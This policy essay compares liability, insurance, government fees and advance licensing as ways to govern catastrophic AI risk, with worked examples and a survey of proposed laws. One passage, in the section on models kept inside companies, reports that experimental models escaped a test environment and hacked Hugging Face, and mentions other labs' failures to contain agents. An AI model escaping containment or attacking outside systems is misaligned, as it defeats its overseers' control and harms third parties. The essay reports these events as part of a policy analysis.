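Suppose the accident injures one person, who is owed $10 million, and one release in five causes such an accident. The expected payable harm is then $2 million. Dividing $10 million by $2 million gives 5, and if the elasticities are equal, S is $5 billion.

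Because of the elasticities, punitive damages are highest for the accidents that reveal most about the larger danger. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. For example, the virus program might cause two kinds of accident, equally likely and equally costly. In one, a customer infects people, with an elasticity of 1. In the other, the program gives a patient bad medical advice, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so punitive damages would be about $8.3 billion for an infection and $1.7 billion for bad advice. The company would still expect to pay $1 billion overall, mostly for accidents that resemble the catastrophe.

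Weil does not always apply the formula this way. He defines CT as expected harm, but then suggests that a jury could add up the harm the system has actually done. In his example, 100 patients lose $100,000 each, and the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that catastrophe is $2 billion, which is divided among the patients at $20 million each. This total is not increased to account for similar projects that never cause an accident. If only one in five such projects caused one, companies would expect to pay $400 million per project for a risk worth $2 billion.

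American law would have to change before a court could award such sums. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove against an AI developer. Courts are also reluctant, on constitutional grounds, to allow awards many times larger than the victim's loss, and $20 million would be 200 times a $100,000 loss, though Weil points to some precedents for high multiples. State courts or legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not overrule a constitutional limit.

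### Insurers as private regulators

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous abilities of their models. A developer that could not get insurance or raise enough money to cover itself could not release its model. Developers would start paying for the risk on the day of release, and an insurer might be more cautious than an overconfident founder. The insurer would in effect decide whether to grant a licence, so the requirement is partly regulation in advance, as Weil admits.

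Insurance cannot replace liability, because a company that will never have to pay damages has little to insure against. Comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this argument against the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. They expect insurers to find it very hard to judge how risky one AI company is compared with another.

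Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay, a problem known as *moral hazard*. An insurer therefore makes a company safer only if its inspections, prices and conditions outweigh this effect. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers could achieve this for frontier AI, but probably not without government intervention.

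Trout contrasts two laws. One would require many AI businesses to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, but insurers would exclude catastrophes, as they do now, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The other would require only the few leading developers to buy cover, of at least $2 billion and only for named catastrophes, and would ban them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that few would offer more than about $500 million, so the developers would have to form a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to force existing insurers into a pool. He favours joint ownership because the owners would profit from research that made all of them safer.

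Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that a government agency would find AI risk just as hard to measure. An insurer that cannot price a company's safeguards precisely can still refuse cover unless the company adopts them. He adds that cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers $3 billion. But he concedes that insurers have failed badly when faced with a kind of disaster they had never considered.

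Even the law Trout prefers would leave most of the losses from a global catastrophe uninsured. He puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company, or 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. The largest technology companies could pay $20 billion themselves. For them, the benefit of insurance would have to come from an insurer that resisted the pressure to release too early, and from precautions against a $20 billion disaster that might also help against a larger one.

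### When no smaller accident comes first

Punitive damages depend on having an accident to punish. The rarer those accidents are, the more each has to carry. For the $1 billion risk in the earlier example, the figures are:

| Releases that cause a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed for each accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $5 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion |
| None | No lawsuit in which to award them |

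At 1 in 20, the damages reach Trout's limit for insurance, and at 1 in 100 they would bankrupt most companies. Weil similarly argues that if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most an insurer could pay. But if there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to give companies enough reason to prevent the most extreme risks.

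Weil sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare, but says that if they are, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do drugs. Misuse may give less warning than he hopes. Someone planning an epidemic has strong reason to stay hidden until ready to attack, and a failed attempt may leave no injured person to sue. But less patient or less skilled criminals may use the same model for smaller attacks first.

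Companies might also prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. The maker of the virus program could block amateurs' clumsy requests while a trained biologist still got what he wanted. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replied that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity.

The formula also protects against a company preventing only small accidents. If the company halves their number without reducing the risk of catastrophe, the punitive damages for each remaining accident double, so its expected bill stays at $1 billion. This works only if juries use expected harm for CT. As Weil notes, it fails if the company eliminates small accidents altogether. In practice it would fail sooner, once accidents became so rare that the damages for each exceeded what the company owned.

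### Asking a jury for the odds

A jury in such a case would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and choosing the lower figure would reduce the award from $5 billion to $500 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects these estimates to be improvised and to vary widely between courts. He suspects that companies would consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on good safeguards.

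Weil suggests that experts could help by testing models. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, some tests would estimate the chance that it is able to do so, and others the chance that it would do so if it were able. Multiplying the two chances by the harm, then adding the results for all the possible catastrophes, gives a minimum figure for N. This method works better for a system that might act by itself than for one that a criminal might misuse. The chance of misuse depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and can obtain the model, which no test of the model can measure.

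Weil also replies that every policy depends on some estimate of the risk. A regulator has to make that estimate before release, while a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed. But he says elsewhere that the jury should judge the risk by what the company knew or should have known at the time, and should not raise the probability because an accident happened. The jury can therefore use the accident to identify which danger to examine, but not to estimate how likely it was.

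This weakens one of the main arguments for liability, which is that nobody needs to agree on the size of a risk if the company can pay for the harm when it comes. If the risk is uninsurable, a court or a government office has to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened.

### When a criminal comes between the company and the victim

American courts do not automatically excuse a company because someone else used its product to commit a crime. They generally ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and a supplier that should have guarded against that crime usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that the criminal caused the harm. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it let anyone download a model and a terrorist group used a modified version to build a biological weapon.

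Weil accepts that some causal links are too remote to support liability. For example, Meta's release of a downloadable model might help rival companies catch up, which might lead OpenAI to rush out a model that causes harm. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, and Weil concedes that governments may need to regulate downloadable models directly.

Victims also have to prove that the attacker used the developer's model and would not have succeeded without it. Ramakrishnan observes that this is easier to prove when customers use a model through the developer's service, which can keep records, than when they download it. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer to offer downloads, even though they are more dangerous.

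Courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when applying them strictly would leave a class of victims without compensation, most importantly for workers with cancers caused by asbestos. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan thinks similar reasoning could help victims of a cyberattack in which the criminal may have used an AI model. But the inference requires proof of carelessness, which is one of his reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability.

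Legislators can also bar such claims. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil argues that AI is different because developers can build safeguards against misuse into a model, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

### Making rivals share the bill

If an AI company cannot pay for all the damage from a catastrophe it causes, the law could require its competitors to pay the rest. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, models this idea on the funds that American insurers use to cover the customers of a failed insurer. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue.

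The company described earlier had $10 billion and no reason to spend $1 billion on safeguards that would halve a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm. If its rivals had to contribute up to $490 billion to the damages, it could still lose only its own $10 billion, so its reasons for care would not change. But the safeguards would save the rivals an expected $2.45 billion, so they would gain by pressing the company to install them, or even by paying for them.

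Friedman expects companies to monitor each other, share safety research and agree on common standards. They would need to see much of each other's secret work, and he suggests explicitly exempting such cooperation from competition law. A company might also take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm it causes. His simplest answer is that the rivals should pay nothing until the company at fault has run out of money, although he worries that this could destroy a company whose safety research the world needs.

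The scheme makes more money available for damages, but a catastrophe could still cost more than companies can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than the AI industry could pay. He also concedes that the scheme achieves little unless courts hold the first company liable.

### A government fee for each new model

Trout's 2024 proposal does not depend on a warning accident or a jury. The government would promise to cover uninsurable disasters, and developers would have to pay a risk-based fee each time they trained a large model. In the earlier example, each of the five companies would pay $1 billion, instead of one unlucky company paying $5 billion. The expected cost is the same, but every company is certain to pay it, and early enough to affect its decision.

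Officials would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, then survey experts on how likely it was. The survey would include the developers because they know most, even though they would want a low fee. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions, respondents earn most by answering honestly. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fine developers heavily for colluding.

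The fees would help fund safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more backers. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four companies would end up with $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single company would get nothing extra.

Honest experts can still be wrong, and the method cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. The fee would also have to reflect both the size of each developer's model and the precautions the developer takes. Trout himself criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants paid for a similar promise, because those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power and so did not reward careful operation. Such a fee is also a prior control, since somebody has to decide how large the risk is before the company can proceed.

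### Prison for executives

Executives may keep their past salaries even if their company goes bankrupt, but no shareholder or insurer could serve a prison sentence for them. The threat of prison would therefore add the most deterrence where a company could cause more harm than it could pay for.

The difficulty is proving personal fault. An executive who never asked about a danger is harder to convict than one who read a report about it and went ahead, so the threat of prison could discourage executives from asking. For civil claims, Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had never employed independent experts to look for such risks. They might also be liable if the company had left out a safety measure that a comparable developer used. A criminal law could punish the same omissions without requiring prosecutors to show what an executive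 believed about the danger.

Prison and damages are weak threats against governments and foreign companies. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. A foreign company may own nothing that a local court can seize. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

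### Liability as a supplement to regulation

In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. That year Ramakrishnan also wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he believed they were appearing, and he now considers regulation in advance urgent.

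Ramakrishnan's main reason is that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products. A test that reveals a danger can help victims prove that the product caused their injury. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive not to test. He thinks the problem is worse for AI, because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

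He adds that a company facing a ruinous lawsuit may take more risks, because it has little to lose by rushing out a new model that might earn enough to save it from bankruptcy.

Legislators could counter some of this by increasing the damages owed by companies that failed to look for a danger or report it. Ramakrishnan supports considering such rules but doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check for dangers before anyone is hurt.

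Lawmakers have so far made little use of liability for frontier AI. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have imposed it on some developers. The law he signed a year later requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people harmed by AI get compensation.

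Weil accepts some regulation, for example to protect models from foreign hackers, but not as the main safeguard. He argues that even AI companies do not know how to make very powerful models safe, so no regulator could write rules that would ensure their safety, except a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability.

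## The case against letting officials forbid a technology in advance

Weil doubts that officials know enough to license AI well. Other critics would object to giving them that power even if they did. Many of these critics spoke up in May 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that companies might have to prove new AI models safe before release, as drug makers do for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The government was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

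Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the alternative to advance bans *permissionless innovation*. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as leaving people free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using narrow laws to deal with particular abuses. A technology that could start an epidemic might well fall under the exception, so whether officials could forbid it in advance would depend largely on who has to prove the threat and how.

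### Deaths that nobody blames on officials

When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, newspapers name the victims, but few people blame the agency when just as many patients die because it delayed a drug that would have saved them. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls the deaths from delay an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse approval too often. The same article argues that delaying an AI model could do even more harm than delaying a drug, because a model has so many uses.

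Officials' bias toward refusal does the most damage when the danger is moderate. Suppose releasing the virus-prediction program would save 10,000 lives through faster vaccines but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 5 million people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives, so release is the better choice, but an official who expects blame only for the epidemic will still refuse. If the epidemic would kill 500 million, the expected loss is 500,000 lives, and the same official is right to refuse.

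Companies have the opposite bias from officials and are likely to approve too much, because they profit from a release and can lose only what they own if it goes wrong. Taking the decision away from officials leaves it with companies.

The public sometimes blames officials for delay. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments, and that year the agency adopted faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. But those patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, while someone whose illness an unreleased AI model might have helped cure has no way of knowing that.

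### Safety through trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), made a more general case against acting early. He contrasted *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to prevent dangers before they do damage, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. He thought resilience usually makes people safer. Many people try new things on a small scale, a few get hurt, and everyone else learns which dangers are real. A regulator who insists on proof of safety before any trial prevents people from gathering the knowledge needed for that proof.

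Bans also push people towards other risks. Walter Olson's book review in *Reason*, "When Safety Becomes Dangerous", mentions that blocking nuclear power means burning more coal, and that needless precautions on airliners raise fares, which puts more people on the roads. Safety tends to rise with wealth, so an expensive rule may cause more deaths than it prevents.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute applies similar reasoning to AI. In a newsletter item that the AI policy group Encode reposted, he says that laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a general-purpose tool that people will use in many settings. He thinks official approval would create a false sense of security.

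Trial and error works only if the errors are survivable and somebody can stop the trial. Nobody can stop the trial once customers have downloaded the virus program.

Wildavsky accepted that societies should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, published in the Public Interest in 1978, he and Sanford Weiner wrote that if a slight error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they warned that the nightmares people can imagine are potentially limitless. A government that tried to prevent them all would never finish, so it needs evidence to pick out a few. Their reasoning allows controls on engineered viruses, but not a rule that every new technology must be proven safe.

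### An advantage for large companies

If approval costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank cannot apply. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, writes that few economists were surprised when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for federal AI licensing in 2023. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, acknowledged in 2018 that large firms find added rules easier to meet.

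Another danger is *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Those companies employ most of the experts and may offer officials their next job. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, makes this charge against Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing by the government or by outside organizations it licenses. The column claims that the likely auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Such ties would be a good reason to choose different auditors, but they would not show that testing is useless.

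Mowshowitz would limit official review to the biggest models from the leading companies. Few start-ups could afford to train one anyway, so an extra $20 million would exclude hardly anybody. But as training gets cheaper, small companies will be able to build models as capable as those that once needed review. Officials would then have to let dangerous models through or extend the rules to the start-ups they had meant to spare.

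The fear of capture is in tension with the fear of excessive caution, because a captured agency would be too lenient. Both could still come true if officials trusted the companies they knew and were strict with newcomers. That would damage competition and do little for safety.

### What an official can ask for in return

Loesel (2026) warns in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a government could extract concessions from AI companies if they needed its approval to earn revenue. Suppose a delay costs a company $50 million a day, and an official hints that approval would come faster if the company did the government an unrelated favour. The company could sue and might win after three months, but by then it would have lost about $4.5 billion, so any favour that costs less than that would be cheaper than winning the lawsuit.

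Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, say the company refused to let the military use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which would have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not stepped in. Castro thinks the dispute would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases.

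The Pentagon, however, pressured the company without having any licensing power. A licensing law could at least limit the bargaining by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. It could also treat silence after a deadline as approval, which would turn the licence into a waiting period and remove much of the official's leverage.

According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), senators from both parties were negotiating a bill before the 2026 midterms that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. But a company may hesitate to sue if it will need the government's approval for its next model.

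### From testing safety to testing opinions

Many AI models produce text, so an agency that tests them will see what they write about politics. Loesel imagines officials asking a company to show that its model won't help users build a cyber weapon, and later asking why the model disagrees with federal policy. People on the American right expect Democrats to do this. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, predicts that regulators will use approvals to suppress what they call disinformation. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) worries about an administration that punishes companies for being "too woke".

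Loesel's example is China. Since March 2022, companies there have had ten working days after starting a service to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, also require registration and a security assessment for services that generate text, images or other content, if they are offered to the public in mainland China and could shape opinion or mobilize people. In practice this includes most chatbots. The measures exempt research and internal use. A company cannot in practice launch a public chatbot until regulators have tested it and accepted its registration, although the measures do not call this a licence.

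The measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a company prepares at least 500 questions its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also prepares at least 500 questions the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics.

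Loesel is right that Chinese officials turned registration into something close to licensing. But the 2023 measures contained the political conditions from the start, and the government already censored the internet. China is therefore poor evidence that a narrow test for weapons risks will grow into a test of opinions. It does show that one procedure can test for both.

In comments on another AI bill, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests requiring standards to be neutral about content, except for a short list of catastrophic harms. Under such a law, an examiner could test whether a model helps people design a pathogen, but could not evaluate its output about the president.

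### Dangerous models that stay inside the company

Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in the newsletter item that Encode reposted that many of the most worrying risks come from how AI companies use their own models internally. Blocking a release does not stop that use, and it gives the company more time with an advanced model that independent experts cannot study.

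Two months later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. They were experimental models that had escaped from a test environment, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack. LawAI reports that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents around that time.

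Keeping a model inside the company does more to prevent deliberate misuse, because far fewer people can reach it. A careless or malicious employee or a thief could still cause harm.

Toner's argument can also support more prior control. Amodei's plan would require companies to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and would let the government block either step. Toner herself suggests that officials could see models early and advise on them but not block them. She says it would have been better if the federal cyber defence agency had had early access to Mythos so that it could help power companies and other essential services prepare.

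### GPT-2 and the next warning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had built and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. No disaster followed, and GPT-2 is weak by today's standards.

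Critics often recall such episodes when a company calls its latest model too dangerous to release. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) treats fears about AI as a moral panic. Noble and McSherry accuse regulators of feeding the "hype" over Mythos. They consider its abilities at most a modest improvement that rivals were already matching. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear gain in finding them.

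The GPT-2 episode shows that developers can misjudge their own models, and that withholding one achieves little if others can soon rebuild it. OpenAI feared fake news and spam, not catastrophe, and said it was unsure of its decision. It reversed that decision within nine months, which a government agency might not have done. But the episode is weak evidence about Mythos, because Anthropic had tested its model and watched it exploit real flaws, while OpenAI was guessing how people might misuse convincing text.

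A long run of false alarms is less reassuring than it seems. If each warning independently has a 5% chance of being right, ten warnings will all be false about 60% of the time. Ten false alarms would discredit someone who had given each warning a 50% chance, because that would happen only about once in 1,000 times. But nobody could tell from ten false alarms whether the true chance was 5% or zero, and a 5% chance of a global catastrophe justifies considerable caution. Warnings of human extinction are a special case, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

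The same numbers also count against drastic measures. If 5% of warnings are real, officials would have to act on twenty, on average, to catch one real danger. Catching it might justify twenty short delays with fixed ends, but probably not twenty permanent bans.

### Where the critics disagree

Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, accepts that the concerns about Mythos are legitimate. He wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models when their developers agree. He argues that mandatory approval would burden American companies while anyone could still download foreign models.

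Noble and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group. They doubt that Mythos was especially dangerous, but their main objection is that the government singled out one company. They want rules that respond to real risks and burden people no more than necessary. Three years earlier, EFF (2023) had rejected the idea that AI regulation was needed to avoid catastrophe, and proposed regulating particular uses, such as automated decisions about jobs and housing.

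Cato's writers put more weight on legislation. Londoño considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but asks Congress to write a law that limits what officials can do (*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, 2026). Londoño also argues that federal law should override state AI laws, to spare companies the cost of complying with different rules in different states (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026). EFF opposes overriding state laws because it thinks this would favour a few rich companies that want to set their own rules.

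Voluntary testing depends on companies' goodwill. Lyons thinks the Mythos case shows that this can work, since Anthropic discovered the danger and held the model back without being ordered to. Hardin (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, draws the opposite lesson, because only Anthropic's choice prevented a wide release and another company might choose differently.

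### Powers improvised in an emergency

Most of these arguments compare licensing with the freedom to release a model. Mowshowitz argues that this freedom may end with the first serious scare, because a government without a prepared procedure will improvise a worse one. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warned on 2 June 2026 that even the new voluntary reviews could become a gatekeeping system. Ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

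Londoño concludes that this system is worse than formal licensing. Outsiders could not tell what had made the models too dangerous, or what would make them safe enough. He argues that a statute would require officials to give public reasons and allow appeals. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objects that nobody could have adjusted to the rule beforehand, because hardly anyone expected officials to use export controls this way. He quotes Anthropic itself as supporting a power to block unsafe releases, if the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

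Loesel would answer that a permanent power passes to every later administration, including ones its creators would never have trusted with it. A licensing agency would also rule on every model it covers, whereas emergency orders may be rare. And a statute stops officials from improvising only if it forbids them to. If Congress created a licensing agency but left the export-control laws unchanged, officials could refuse a licence under the new law and still withdraw an approved model under the export-control laws.

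## The case for using both

Most states already combine prior control with liability, so the practical question is how much to rely on each. Steven Shavell gave an influential answer in the 1980s, and most recent American proposals on AI combine the two in some way.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making people pay for the accidents they cause with requiring precautions in advance. He named four factors that decide which method works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay, whether that person might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

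Shavell's examples appear in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A man who chops down a tree in his backyard knows far more than any official about whether it will hit his neighbour's garage, so the law can leave the decision to him and make him pay if he gets it wrong. By contrast, officials can easily find out how to pasteurize milk safely. They may also understand some risks better than the companies that create them, such as the slow effects of a chemical on health.

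The threat of liability is weaker when the responsible party can't pay full damages, as may be true of the owner of a hotel that burns down or a dam that collapses. It is also weaker when the responsible party might never be sued. Someone with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was her workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Other harms are spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue.

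Liability is cheaper to run than inspection, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas inspectors have to check careful and careless people alike. If proper care prevented every accident, liability would cost nothing to run, but inspection would still cost money.

For a globally catastrophic misuse, two of these factors clearly favour prior control. No company could pay for the harm, and victims might be unable to trace it to a particular product. Running costs hardly matter, since a regulator with a budget of $500 million a year would pay for itself by removing a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of $10 trillion in harm.

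The company that sells the virus-prediction program knows the most about how well its safeguards work, while intelligence agencies are more likely to know who is trying to build a weapon.

### How a minimum standard and liability work together

In Shavell's model, a company spends an amount *x* on care, which gives it a chance *p(x)* of causing an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as low as possible. A company that faces only liability keeps a different sum as low as possible:

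x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident, *y* is what the company owns, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds the assets, the company spends too little on safety. But more dangerous companies still spend more than safer ones, until the harm they could do exceeds what they own.

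A regulator, by contrast, can force companies to spend enough on safety, but Shavell assumes that it cannot tell which companies are more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a company of average dangerousness. It makes safer companies spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

When both are used, every company must meet a minimum standard and also pay for any harm it causes. Liability pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed the minimum. The regulator can therefore set the minimum lower than it otherwise would, which saves the safer companies money.

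Shavell illustrates this with companies that could do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. With both methods, the best minimum depends on how strong the threat of liability is:

| What each company owns | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Best minimum spending on care |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
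| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

When companies own $80,000, the $70 minimum affects only those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already makes the others spend more. When companies own $60,000 and half of victims never sue, liability is too weak to make any company spend more than the minimum, so using both is no better than regulation alone.

### Two AI companies that look the same

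The same reasoning applies to larger sums. Suppose each of two AI companies has a 1% chance of supplying the model that a terrorist uses in an attack. Basic care, such as refusing plainly dangerous requests, costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 0.5%. Extra care, such as verifying every customer's identity, costs another $100 million and cuts the chance to 0.1%. An attack would do $10 billion of harm with the first company's model and $100 billion with the second's, but the regulator cannot tell which company is which.

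Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| No care | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Basic care only | $60 million | $510 million |
| Basic and extra care | $120 million | $210 million |

Ideally the first company would take only basic care and the second would take both basic and extra care, for a total of $270 million. A regulator that has to treat them alike can require only basic care from each company, for a total of $570 million, or extra care as well, for $330 million. If it cannot rely on liability, it should require extra care, even though this wastes $60 million on the first company.

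Now suppose the regulator requires basic care and the courts make companies pay for harm. Extra care would reduce the chance of an attack involving the second company's technology by 0.4 percentage points. That is worth spending $100 million on only if the company expects to lose more than $25 billion if the attack happens. A company with $60 billion and an even chance of escaping liability would expect to lose $30 billion, so it would take extra care. The first company would stop at basic care, because extra care would save it at most $40 million. The total is $270 million, which is the ideal.

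If the second company has only $20 billion at stake, extra care would save it $80 million, so it would not spend the $100 million. The total rises to $570 million, and the regulator would do better to require both companies to take extra care.

Requiring basic care matters for companies with little to lose. A company with more than $2 billion at stake would take basic care without being told to. But if the first company had only $1 billion at stake, basic care would cost it $10 million and save it $5 million, so it would do nothing without the requirement.

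### Why larger harms favour stricter rules

A regulator is unlikely to know exactly how much a company has at stake. Suppose the regulator in the example relies on liability for the extra care. If the second company has more than $25 billion to lose, society saves the $60 million that the first company would have wasted. If it doesn't, society is $240 million worse off than if the regulator had required extra care of both. The regulator should therefore rely on liability only if it is at least 80% sure that the second company has more than $25 billion to lose.

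If an attack with the second company's model would do $10 trillion of harm, the company still needs only $25 billion at stake to choose extra care. But a wrong guess now costs society almost $40 billion, while a right one saves only $60 million, so the regulator would have to be more than 99.8% sure that its guess was right. The best combination therefore moves closer to strict regulation as the possible harm grows.

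Liability would still be useful for the smaller harms the same company might cause and could pay for, such as a fraud or a failed attack that injures a few people.

Regulators may also know about a danger that companies underestimate. Shavell extends his model to this case, using an example in which companies with $80,000 in assets expect a hidden danger to add $10,000 to the harm from an accident. If the regulator learns that it will add $20,000, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81. If the regulator learns that it will add nothing, there should be no minimum. Similarly, an intelligence report that terrorists were trying to use a particular kind of AI model could justify a stricter rule for as long as the threat lasted.

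In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how the possible harms are distributed and how much each precaution reduces the risk, but nobody knows these things about frontier AI. Shavell also leaves out what the public gains from a product, so his model cannot show whether a company should release the product at all.

### When each AI law lets officials act

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe differ most over how early officials may stop a company. The measures below start with those that would let officials intervene earliest.

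| Measure | When officials can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Before training, internal use or release | Published on 30 November 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Before harm, through a court | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Before harm, by a decision of the European Commission | Enforcement powers date from August 2026 |
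| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Before harm, by order of the US commerce secretary | Before House committees; sponsors are rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Before harm, through a federal court | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | After a specified incident | Before the House |
| California's SB 53 | No power to block a model as too dangerous | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No power to block a model as too dangerous | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

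Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, relies on voluntary reviews.

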